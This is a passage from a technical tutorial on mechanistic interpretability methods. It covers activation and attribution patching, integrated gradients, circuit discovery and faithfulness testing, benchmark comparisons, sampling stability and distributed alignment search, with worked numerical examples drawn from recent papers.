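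Both papers prefer the logit difference, but it can also mislead. On the alternative input, the logit of "subordinate" is well above that of "boss", and the difference is −2.0. If a swap damages the model so badly that the two logits become equal, the difference rises to 0, which is a normalised effect of 0.4. Most of the 0.5 in the worked example could therefore come from damage. Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the two logits separately. If the logit of "subordinate" falls while that of "boss" stays the same, damage is a plausible explanation. Swapping in an activation from another sentence whose answer is "subordinate" can also serve as a control. This should leave the logit difference near −2.0, so if the difference rises towards 0, the swap itself is causing the change.

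### Positions and layers

A researcher can follow the difference between two inputs through the model by swapping the activation at every layer and token in turn. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, did this for OLMo-2-13B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. One prompt was "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", and the other had "actor" in place of "linguist". In early layers, swapping the activation at the subject of the first sentence changed the answer, but in late layers the swap had to be at the final token.

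Both ends of this pattern follow from how transformers work. Before the first layer, the vector at "actor" represents only that word, so replacing it is equivalent to typing "linguist". After the last layer, the model computes its prediction from the final token's vector alone, so replacing that vector must produce the other answer. Swaps at the layers in between are more informative, because they show where attention carries the difference from the changed word to the final token.

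Zhang and McCoy also tested whether these swaps change only who the subject is. They modelled each activation as a combination of words and their roles, such as "linguist" in the role of subject, and used this model to predict the swapped activation. Inserting the predicted activations had almost the same effects as ordinary swaps, with correlations above 0.999 in all three models. This is good evidence that the swaps change only the subject, at least for sentences with this fixed structure.

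But the answer in these prompts already appears in the text. In the boss pair, the model has to infer "boss", which isn't in the text, from "gives orders". Following the difference through the layers would show where the difference is at each depth, but not whether it still represents "gives" or already represents "boss".

Swapping the outputs of attention and MLP modules separately can help here, especially with two kinds of pairs. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) used this approach to study how Llama 2-7B reassembles words they had split into two tokens. The model reassembles some splits well, such as "po" and "or", and others badly, such as "err" and "or". They copied activations from the good case into the bad one and measured how close the result came to the model's normal representation of "poor".

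When the two words shared their second token, as here, swapping the attention output of a single early layer closed 53% of the gap. Since the second token was identical, the difference had to come from the first token through attention. For pairs that shared the first token, such as "folder" and "food", swapping the same attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while swapping that layer's MLP output closed 53%. Attention was carrying information from the first token to the second, where the MLP combined it with the second token's own. The two kinds of piano pair, one for the turn and one for the starting position, allow a similar comparison.

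The same study shows that swapping several attention heads together can have an effect larger than the sum of their separate effects. Swapping one head closed 17% of the gap and swapping two others together closed 7%, but swapping all three closed 39%. A search that ranks heads by their individual effects would underestimate the two heads in the second swap.

### When a late swap moves only the answer

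Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to both words and raises the score of "Prize". If the alternative input consists of random words, denoising the neuron alone, by copying in its activation from the "Nobel Peace" run, restores "Prize", even though the head and both words are necessary. This happens because the copied activation already contains the result of the earlier steps.

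This affects how one should read *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026). The study swapped residual-stream activations between two contexts of an ambiguous word such as "bank". It then measured how many of the ten most likely next words matched those of the context from which the activation came. For words with unrelated meanings, the average shares were:

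| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.34 | 0.77–0.79 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28–0.34 | 0.73–0.78 | 0.95–0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.23–0.24 | 0.66–0.69 | 0.95 |

Scott and colleagues conclude that late-layer representations directly determine the output. This supports their main argument that the model still distinguishes the two meanings even though their late representations look more alike, but it provides little evidence about where the model works out the meaning. Near the end of the network, the residual stream at the prediction position contains nearly everything the model will use to choose the next word. Replacing it would change the prediction even if the model had worked out the meaning many layers earlier.

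The rise from early to middle layers is more informative because it suggests that much of the relevant context has reached the swapped position by the middle layers. But the early values are hard to interpret. The study kept pairs whose top predictions overlapped by less than 0.4 before any swap, so a share of 0.34 may mean the swap did nothing.

To find out whether a component holds the answer or something used to compute it, one can swap between inputs that differ in more than one way. The four piano inputs are suitable for this. Suppose we take an activation from the run in which the piano starts in front and Ali turns left, where the answer is "right". The table shows what should happen if the component holds only the direction of the turn, only the starting position, or only the final answer:

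| Swap into the run with | Answer before | Holds the turn | Holds the start | Holds the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| piano in front, Ali turns right | left | right | left | right |
| piano behind, Ali turns left | left | left | right | right |
| piano behind, Ali turns right | right | left | left | right |

Each kind of component produces a different column. The last row is useful because both inputs have the answer "right". If the swap produces "left", the component can't simply be holding the answer, and the model must have combined the swapped information with the rest of the scene. Since "in front of" and "behind" have different lengths, the researcher has to align the tokens from the end of the prompt or reword the two starting positions to match in length.

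Some of the top neurons that Han and colleagues found at the final token may likewise hold an answer rather than compute it. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes a related distinction between where information takes effect during a run and where in the model's weights it comes from. Activation patching finds where the information takes effect, but a researcher who wants to edit the model's concept of "boss" may need to find the weights it comes from.

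### When later components compensate

Removing a component changes the input to every later component that reads from it, and some of these may compensate for the loss. When Wang and colleagues ablated one of the heads that copy the correct name in GPT-2 small, other heads that had contributed little before began to copy the name instead. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues named this kind of self-repair the Hydra effect. Heimersheim and Nanda report that later components in the McGrath study made up for about 70% of the lost contribution.

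Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit difference in the boss example. If we remove it and later heads compensate for 70% of the loss, the logit difference falls by only 0.6. The gap between the two inputs is 5.0, so the head's normalised effect appears to be 0.12 instead of 0.40. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the remaining 30% is usually still large enough to notice.

Compensation is a more serious problem for selectivity, because it may differ between concepts. Suppose the head also adds 2.0 to the logit difference on left/right pairs, but only those pairs have a backup. Removing the head then lowers the logit difference by 2.0 for "boss" and by 0.6 for "left". The specificity score described earlier would be 2.0/2.6, or 0.77, even though the head contributes equally to both.

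One check is to remove the head while holding all later components at their activations from the original run. Since those components can't respond to the removal, this measures the head's direct contribution. Comparing it with the result of ordinary removal shows how much the model compensated. However, this method also removes any legitimate effect the head has through later components, so a head that carries "gives" to a neuron that computes "boss" would appear to do nothing.

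Researchers can also remove the head together with its possible backups. Without some idea of which heads to try, this can require many tests, since 1,000 heads form 499,500 pairs. Denoising finds backup paths with fewer tests when both paths are active on the original input. It may miss a backup that stays inactive until the main head fails, because that backup's stored activation contributes little.

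How much a model appears to recover also depends on the measure. Scott and colleagues set the residual stream at one layer to zero and measured how well later layers separated the two meanings of a word. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between the two representations fell by about 14% at most, which suggests that the model had largely recovered. But the difference between its next-word predictions for the two meanings fell by 95–100%. In GPT-2 Small and Qwen2.5-32B, zeroing an early layer removed nearly all of both differences. The researchers could not find an architectural feature that explained why Llama behaved differently.

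## Scoring every component at once and tracing connections

Swapping activations one at a time is practical for layers and attention heads, but takes too long for neurons. The 352,000 runs calculated in the previous section cover only one minimal pair, so 1,000 pairs would require 352 million runs. At 100 runs per second, that would take about 41 days for a single concept.

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates the effects of all these swaps using two forward passes per pair, one on each input, and one backward pass. The 1,000 pairs then require only 3,000 passes. Han and colleagues used this method to score their neurons.

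### A straight-line estimate

Let $D(a)$ be the logit difference on the original input as a function of one neuron's activation $a$. An exact swap changes $a$ from its original value to its value on the alternative input. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates the result by following the tangent to $D$ at the original value:

$$D(a_{\text{alt}}) \approx D(a_{\text{orig}}) + (a_{\text{alt}} - a_{\text{orig}})\,\frac{\partial D}{\partial a}\Big|_{\text{original run}}$$

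Rearranging gives the attribution score, which estimates how much the swap would lower the logit difference:

$$s = (a_{\text{orig}} - a_{\text{alt}})\,\frac{\partial D}{\partial a}\Big|_{\text{original run}} \approx D(a_{\text{orig}}) - D(a_{\text{alt}})$$

A positive score means the neuron's original activation favours the original answer. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) subtracts in this order. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) subtracts in the opposite order but takes the gradient of $-D$, so the two sign changes cancel.

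Because the gradient comes from the original run, the score estimates the effect of noising, which copies activations from the alternative run into the original run. Taking the gradient on the alternative run instead gives an estimate for denoising. The two estimates can disagree, as can the exact measurements.

Here are three invented neurons for the boss/subordinate pair:

| Neuron | Original activation | Alternative activation | Gradient | Score |
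|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Swapping neuron A should lower the logit difference by (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4, or 0.6. The logit differences for this pair were 3.0 and −2.0, so neuron A accounts for about 12% of the gap. Neuron B has a gradient of zero, perhaps because it raises the logits of "boss" and "subordinate" equally. Ranking neurons only by how much their activations differ between the inputs would still put B first, because its difference is by far the largest. Neuron C strongly influences the answer but doesn't distinguish the two inputs.

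### When the estimate fails

The tangent describes only small changes, and a swap can be a large one. Suppose raising a neuron's activation increases the logit difference by 4 per unit up to an activation of 1.0, and has no effect beyond that. The neuron's activation is 2.0 on the original input and 0 on the alternative. An exact swap lowers the logit difference by 4.0, but the gradient at 2.0 is zero, so the neuron gets the same zero score as the irrelevant neuron B. This problem, called saturation, can also happen in attention, where a head that already gives 99% of its attention to one word barely responds to small changes.

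The estimate can also be too high. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared estimated and exact effects in a small model that completes Python documentation. The correlation was fairly weak ($R^2$ = 0.27), and the estimates were on average about twice as large. For the worst outliers, the curve flattened on the way to the alternative activation, so the tangent overshot.

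Integrated gradients, a method Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues published in 2017, replaces the single gradient with the average gradient along the path between the two inputs. In the saturated example, the gradients at activations of 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 are 4, 4, 0, 0 and 0, which average 1.6. Multiplying this average by the change in activation from 0 to 2.0 gives an estimate of 3.2. The neuron no longer looks irrelevant, although the estimate is still below the true value of 4.0. Using more points would bring it closer.

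There are two ways to move along the path. One is to change the activations directly, as in this example, but this has to be done separately for each layer. With five steps and 32 layers, it takes 160 forward passes. The other is to blend the two inputs and let the model compute all its activations from the blend, which takes only five. Hanna and colleagues use this cheaper version:

$$s = (a_{\text{orig}} - a_{\text{alt}})\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial D}{\partial a}\Big|_{x_{\text{alt}} + \frac{k}{m}(x_{\text{orig}} - x_{\text{alt}})}$$

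where $x$ stands for the token vectors at the start of the model and $m$ is the number of steps. The blend is possible only with vectors, since there is no word halfway between "gives" and "gets". The two inputs also have to line up token by token.

Blending the inputs also helps find backup components. If either of two heads is enough to produce "boss", noising them one at a time misses both. Blending weakens both heads together until the answer starts to depend on them, so both get a positive score.

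Integrated gradients also allow measures of change that ordinary attribution patching can't use, such as the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's next-word distribution has moved from the original. On the unmodified run, the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero, so every gradient is zero and ordinary attribution patching gives every component a score of zero. Integrated gradients use gradients at the blended inputs, which are not zero.

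Hanna and colleagues compared the ordinary and averaged estimates with exact swaps in GPT-2 small. The averaged scores, from integrated gradients, correlated more strongly with the exact effects on every task, always above 0.8. But their errors were not consistently smaller, and the ordinary method better reproduced the exact ranking across all connections. Integrated gradients did better only near the top of the ranking, for roughly the first 50 connections, which are the ones that matter for locating a concept.

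### From components to connections

Researchers can score the edges of the model's graph, which are the connections between components, to find out which later components use an attention head's output. A high score for the head itself doesn't show this. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so a researcher can replace one head's contribution to a single later component and leave its contributions to the others unchanged. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges between its heads and MLP blocks.

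The first widely used automatic method was ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), which Arthur Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023. It works backwards from the model's output. At each edge, it swaps in the activation from the alternative input and measures the change in the output. If the change is below a chosen threshold, it removes the edge permanently. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes that this requires a separate forward pass for every edge, which can be very slow. The advantage is that each test takes the earlier removals into account. If either of two heads is enough for "boss", ACDC will discard the first one it tests but keep the second, because the second is necessary once the first is gone.

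Edge attribution patching, which Syed and colleagues developed, estimates the effects of all edges at once. For an edge from component $u$ to a later component $v$, the score is

$$s_{u\to v} = (z_u^{\text{orig}} - z_u^{\text{alt}})\cdot\nabla_{v} D$$

where $z_u$ is the output of $u$ and $\nabla_v D$ is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the input of $v$. Suppose a head's output differs between the two inputs by (1.0, −0.5), using two dimensions for simplicity. If the gradient at the input of one MLP block is (0.6, 0.2), the edge to that block scores 0.6 − 0.1, or 0.5. If the gradient at another block is (0.1, 0.2), the edge to it scores 0.1 − 0.1, or 0. The model apparently uses the head's output in the first block only.

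A component's score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing edges. A head with one edge at 0.5 and another at −0.5 therefore scores zero, even though both edges affect the answer. Edge scores can reveal such heads. Syed and colleagues rank edges by the absolute value of the score, so their circuits include edges that work against the correct answer.

Syed and colleagues compared edge attribution patching with ACDC on three tasks whose circuits other researchers had already traced by hand. Edge attribution patching recovered the known circuits better on two of the tasks, and ACDC did better on the third. The two better results are surprising because edge attribution patching only approximates the measurements that ACDC makes, and its approximation was poor on the documentation task. But to recover a circuit, the scores only have to separate important edges from unimportant ones. On the documentation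 task, running ACDC on the edges that edge attribution patching had kept gave better results than edge attribution patching alone. The comparison assumes that the hand-traced circuits are right, and Syed and colleagues acknowledge that these circuits are imperfect.

### Testing whether a circuit is faithful

A circuit is faithful if the model still behaves the same way when everything outside the circuit is ablated. In the usual test, the model runs on the original input, but every edge outside the circuit carries its activation from the alternative input. If $m(C)$ is the resulting logit difference with circuit $C$ intact, $m(N)$ that of the full model, and $m(\varnothing)$ that with every edge replaced, then

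$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

With every edge replaced, the model behaves as it does on the alternative input. In the boss example, $m(N)$ is 3.0 and $m(\varnothing)$ is −2.0. If the circuit alone produces a logit difference of 2.0, its faithfulness is (2.0 + 2.0)/(3.0 + 2.0), or 0.8. The sufficiency score described earlier doesn't subtract the baseline, so it would be 2.0/3.0, or 0.67. A faithfulness above 1 usually means the circuit leaves out components that oppose the original answer.

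The edges with the highest scores don't always form a working circuit. If a circuit contains a head but none of the edges leading into it, the head receives only alternative activations and contributes nothing. Hanna and colleagues found many such heads in the circuits that ordinary edge attribution patching produced for sentences such as "The keys on the cabinet", where GPT-2 small has to predict "are" rather than "is". At 100 and 200 edges, nothing remained after the researchers removed the disconnected parts, and the circuits stayed completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. Integrated gradients avoided the problem by giving a high score to the essential edge from the token vectors to the first MLP block.

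Of the six tasks Hanna and colleagues tested, the closest to an EWoK concept asks for a word's category. After "diamonds, and other", the model should predict "gems". At 2,000 edges, the circuits from ordinary edge attribution patching were only about half faithful, while those from integrated gradients with the KL divergence were fully faithful. Circuits based on exact swaps also fell short of full faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues are cautious about the integrated gradients result, because the method may have scored well by leaving out important heads that work against the correct category. Exact swaps did clearly better on the task of completing a sentence with "Mary", where the faithfulness of their circuits soon passed 0.8, while both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6 when they used the logit difference.

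Faithfulness can also show whether two tasks share a mechanism, by measuring how much of the behaviour on one task is recovered by the other task's circuit. The circuit for categories and the circuit for capital cities, which completes phrases such as "Tirana, the capital of", had a node overlap of 0.58, meaning that 58% of the components in at least one circuit were in both. The category circuit recovered 61% of the behaviour on capitals, but the capitals circuit recovered only 20% on categories, partly because the category circuit was much larger. Node overlap can't show this difference because it is the same in both directions. Someone who finds that the circuits for "left" and "above" share half their components should therefore test each circuit on the other concept before concluding that the two share a mechanism.

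### Testing whether a circuit is complete

A faithful circuit may still leave out parts of the mechanism. A circuit is complete if it contains every component that matters for the behaviour, including backup components and those that make the answer less likely. Wang and colleagues test this by ablating the same components in the circuit and in the full model. If the circuit is complete, both should respond in the same way.

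The head from the previous section adds 2.0 to the logit difference, and its backups make up for 70% of its loss. Removing the head therefore lowers the logit difference by 0.6 in the full model, but by 2.0 in a circuit that lacks the backups. The faithfulness test would not have detected this difference, because the full model and the circuit behaved identically before the removal.

Choosing what to ablate is difficult. Even a circuit of 20 components has over a million subsets, and Hanna and colleagues point out that nobody knows which random ablations are sensible. They tried to make their circuits complete by including edges with large negative scores, but could not show that they had succeeded. Most published circuits have much better evidence for faithfulness than for completeness. This matters when removing a concept from a model, because components left out of the circuit may keep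 the concept working.

### Comparing the methods on a benchmark

Faithfulness depends on the size of the circuit, so results from different papers are hard to compare. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, tests each method at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. It then computes two scores:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

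where $C_k$ is the circuit that contains a share $k$ of the edges. CPR (circuit performance ratio) rewards circuits that give the right answer as strongly as possible. CMD (circuit-model distance) measures how far the circuits are from the full model, so zero is best.

The benchmark has four tasks: choosing the right name, as in the Mary example, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours stated in the prompt, and school science questions from a set called ARC. The four models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. These are some of the CMD scores on the public test set, where lower is better:

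| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | Colours, Gemma-2 2B | Easy science, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Exact swaps, edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
| Attribution patching, edges | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| The same with integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
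| Attribution patching, neurons | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.67 |

Overall, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients did best. Exact swaps were too slow for the larger models, and on Qwen they did much worse than the estimates. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because they used fewer examples for exact swaps, or because swapping edges one at a time doesn't predict the effect of removing many together.

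The low scores for neurons may not count against studies such as the one by Han and colleagues, because the two are hard to compare. The benchmark's "neurons" are the individual dimensions of a component's output, not the hidden units of an MLP block. Including one also counts as including a share of all its outgoing edges, so neuron circuits reach the size limit quickly. On CPR, however, the same neuron method beat all the edge methods on the colour questions in Llama, scoring 1.69 against 1.05 for edges with integrated gradients.

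The benchmark also provides little evidence about very small circuits, because they cover only a small part of the 0-to-1 scale over which the integrals are taken. Suppose a method's circuits fail completely with up to 1% of the edges and work perfectly with 2% or more. Its CMD would be only about 0.015, as good as the best scores in the table. For someone who hopes to find "boss" in 0.1% of a model, the faithfulness at that size is more useful than the overall score.

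Pairs built from science questions such as "How does a tiger get stripes?" locate how the model picks a letter, even though the questions seem close to the concepts in EWoK. The alternative input asks the same question and changes only the order of the answers or their letters, so both inputs require the same knowledge about tigers and comparing them cancels it out. None of the four tasks therefore measures how well a method locates a concept.

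Researchers entered new methods in a shared task later in 2025, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe. Three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits:

- Philipp Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores from several existing methods. On the names task in GPT-2 small, this raised CPR to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients.
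- Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues resampled the data and discarded edges whose scores changed sign from sample to sample. Their CMD scores were mostly among the best, but on the colour questions in Llama they got 0.45, where ordinary edge attribution patching got 0.09.
- Nicolò Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from input to output. Their CMD on the names task was 0.02 in GPT-2 small and 0.57 in Qwen.

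Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is a clear winner. The small differences between methods also deserve little weight. The comparison labels all scores as private test set results, but the scores for the older methods match those that Mueller and colleagues reported for the public test set. The leaderboard remained open after the shared task.

### How much circuits change with the sample

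A researcher who writes 1,000 boss/subordinate pairs could have written a different 1,000. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much the choice of examples affects the circuits found with edge attribution patching and its variants. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: completing a sentence with the right name, matching a verb to its subject, and predicting a year later than a given one.

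They first measured how much an edge's effect varies from one pair to the next. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation was often close to half the mean with exact swaps, but often exceeded the mean with attribution patching. The approximation therefore adds a lot of noise to effects that already vary. Averaging over many pairs removes much of this variation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging 1,000 independent pairs leaves an uncertainty of about 3% of the mean. But choosing a circuit requires a cutoff, and a tiny change in score can move an edge near the cutoff into or out of the circuit.

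To measure the effect on whole circuits, they used bootstrap resampling. This means drawing pairs at random from the dataset, with repeats allowed, until the sample is as large as the original. They did this 100 times, searched for a circuit each time, and compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit:

| What changed | Mean overlap (Jaccard) | Share of inputs where circuit and model disagree |
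|---|---|---|
| Resampled pairs | 0.56 | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

An overlap of 0.56 means that two circuits of 20 edges each would share about 14. Oddly, resampling the same pairs changed the circuits more than collecting new pairs did. This may be partly because a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct pairs. The rows also don't cover quite the same tasks, because the study did not paraphrase the verb sentences.

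The method's settings mattered even more. On the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, seven variants of the search produced circuits of 10 to 33 edges. Six of them disagreed with the model on 19–20% of inputs. One of these six was the median circuit, and the other five had overlaps with it of 0.09 to 0.57. Very different sets of edges can therefore account for the same behaviour about equally well. The results for the names task in the same model are less informative. Those circuits had at most 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of inputs, and there is no particular reason to expect circuits that don't do the task to overlap.

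Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. They note that the Jaccard index treats all edges equally, so a circuit may have a stable core of strong edges even when its total overlap is low. A researcher can look for such a core by recording how often each component appears. A neuron that is among the top "boss" neurons in 95 of 100 resamples is a much better candidate than one that appears in 40.

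Resampling also provides a baseline for comparing concepts. Suppose the top neurons for "left" and "above" overlap by 0.5. If the top neurons from two resamples of the "left" pairs overlap by 0.9, "left" and "above" use partly different neurons. If they overlap by only 0.55, nearly all of the apparent difference between the two concepts could be due to sampling.

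## Looking for directions and features instead of neurons

The methods so far score units built into the architecture, such as neurons and attention heads. But a neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts, and one concept can involve many neurons.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network of two hidden neurons that gives a positive output only when both of its inputs are 1. To give the inputs a meaning, let $p$ be 1 for a solid ball and 0 for a hollow one, let $q$ be 1 for steel and 0 for wood, and let a positive output mean that the ball sinks. The network computes

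$$h_1 = 0.94\,p - 0.34\,q \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,p + 0.94\,q \qquad \text{output} = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$$

| Ball | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hollow, wood | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | floats |
| solid, wood | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | floats |
| hollow, steel | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | floats |
| solid, steel | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | sinks |

Both neurons respond to both properties, so neither is a "solid" neuron. If we copy neuron 1 from the solid steel ball's run into the hollow steel ball's run, the output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, and the answer is still "floats". Copying neuron 2 instead gives −0.86, which also means "floats". A search that swaps one neuron at a time and checks whether the answer changes would miss "solid", although the network uses it.

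Copying both neurons works for these two balls because they differ only in being solid or hollow. But if we copy both neurons from the solid *wooden* ball, we also copy the information that it is wooden, and the network outputs "floats". We can avoid this by copying a direction instead. Making a hollow ball solid adds the vector (0.94, 0.34) to the activations, whatever the ball is made of. If we copy only the position along this direction from the solid wooden ball to the hollow steel ball, the steel ball's activations change from (−0.34, 0.94) to (0.60, 1.28). These are the activations of a solid steel ball, so the network outputs "sinks".

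### Superposition

The ball network has two concepts and two dimensions, so the concepts can have perpendicular directions. A language model probably needs to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, it stores them along directions that are not quite perpendicular, so the concepts interfere with each other somewhat.

For example, three concepts can share two dimensions if their directions are 120° apart. When one concept is active at strength 1, the activation measures 1 along that concept's direction and −0.5 along the other two. A nonlinear function that sets negative values to zero removes this interference. If two concepts are active together, each measures only 0.5, so this works best when few concepts are active at once. Interference is much weaker in a large space. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream, two random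 directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04, where 0 means perpendicular.

Much of this work assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which says that an activation is the sum of one vector per concept. Zhang and McCoy point out that a plain sum loses structure, because the vectors for "Ali", "Wei" and "gives orders" add up to the same total whoever gives the orders. Combining each word with its role, as in their swapping experiment, avoids this because "Ali as subject" and "Ali as object" then have different vectors. On this account, swapping Ali and Wei changes the activation along a direction that depends on the two names. A single "boss" direction learned from pairs about Ali and Wei may therefore fail for other people, and a researcher may need a space of several dimensions.

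A neuron search can still be useful alongside a search for directions, because the nonlinear function in an MLP block acts on each neuron separately. This sets neurons apart from the dimensions of the residual stream.

### Distributed alignment search

Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find such directions by training. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching in a transformed basis. To look for a concept:

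1. Choose a layer, a token and the number of dimensions $k$ that the concept may occupy.
2. Run the model on both members of a pair and store the activations, $h_{\text{orig}}$ and $h_{\text{alt}}$.
3. Rotate both activations with a matrix that starts out random. Replace the first $k$ coordinates of the alternative activation with those of the original, and rotate the result back.
4. Let the later layers compute the answer from this mixed activation.
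5. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to make the answer that the concept predicts more probable. The model's own weights stay fixed.
6. Repeat over many pairs, then test the rotation on pairs that played no part in training.

If the columns of $P$ are the $k$ learned directions, perpendicular and of length 1, the swap in step 3 and the training objective are

$$h_{\text{mixed}} = h_{\text{alt}} + PP^{\top}(h_{\text{orig}} - h_{\text{alt}}) \qquad\qquad \min_{P}\; -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log p\big(y^{*} \mid x_{\text{alt}},\, h \leftarrow h_{\text{mixed}}\big)$$

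where $y^{*}$ is the predicted answer. In the ball network, $P$ would be the single column (0.94, 0.34).

When the inputs differ only in the concept, $y^{*}$ is always the original answer, so training can't distinguish a direction for the concept from one for the answer. The four piano inputs also help with this problem, because some swaps between them should produce an answer that is wrong for both original inputs.

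Researchers used to choose the number of dimensions by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, a variant that sets this number during training by learning a mask over the rotated dimensions.

Geiger and colleagues measure success by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer. They trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, so that (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) both count as true. DAS found subspaces for the two "same or different" judgments with up to 100% accuracy, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 60%, and guessing gives 50%.

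A second experiment shows that a perfect score can mislead. A version of BERT, an older language model, had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, such as whether "talking in a car" follows from "talking in a taxi". DAS found a subspace that appeared to hold the relation between the two words, again with 100% accuracy. But when the researchers learned a second rotation inside that subspace, it separated almost perfectly (98%) into the identities of the two words. The subspace held the words themselves, and the model still had to compute their relation later. In the network that compared objects, the same test stayed at chance, so the network had computed "same" as a separate piece of information. A subspace for "boss" needs this test too, since it may hold only the word "gives".

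They also tried DAS on untrained networks that answered at chance. DAS couldn't raise the accuracy in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. So a successful swap in a wide layer is weak evidence that the network has learned the concept.

### Changing one attribute and leaving others alone

A subspace trained only on the target concept may also capture other concepts, because nothing in the training penalizes this. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests for this problem using facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For instance, while the model processes "Paris is in the continent of", the researcher replaces the activations in a candidate "continent" subspace with those from a run on "Tokyo is a large city". The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia",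 but the same swap during "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French".

The share of swaps that change the target attribute correctly is the Cause score, and the share that leave other attributes alone is the Iso score. The average of the two is the Disentangle score:

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

These were some of the best scores in Llama2-7B, in percent:

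| What is swapped | Cities and other entities not seen in training | Prompts not seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Dimensions chosen by a trained mask | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| A DAS subspace | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| A DAS subspace also trained to leave other attributes alone | 60.1 | 65.6 |

An intervention that does nothing would score about 50, because it never changes the target but leaves everything else alone. Even DAS scored only a few points above that. Swapping the "continent" subspace from ordinary DAS also changed the time zone 62% of the time. Huang and colleagues reduced such side effects by adding a second term to the loss, which trains the swap to preserve the answers about other attributes. They still could not separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. All five methods that learned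 from labels did poorly on the same pairs, which suggests that the overlap is in the model.

RAVEL covers facts about particular things, but its two tests also apply to concepts. Intervening on a subspace for the direction of a turn should change the answer to piano questions and leave "boss" unchanged. It should also leave the piano's starting position unchanged, which is a harder test because direction and position are both spatial.

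The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, discussed above for its circuit scores, also tests methods for locating variables inside an activation. DAS did best on these tests too, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary dimensions.

### A pathway the model does not normally use

In late 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that swapping activations in a subspace can change the answer as predicted even if the model doesn't normally use that subspace. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output. Its three hidden units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and the output weights are $(0, 2, 1)$. Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first holds the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

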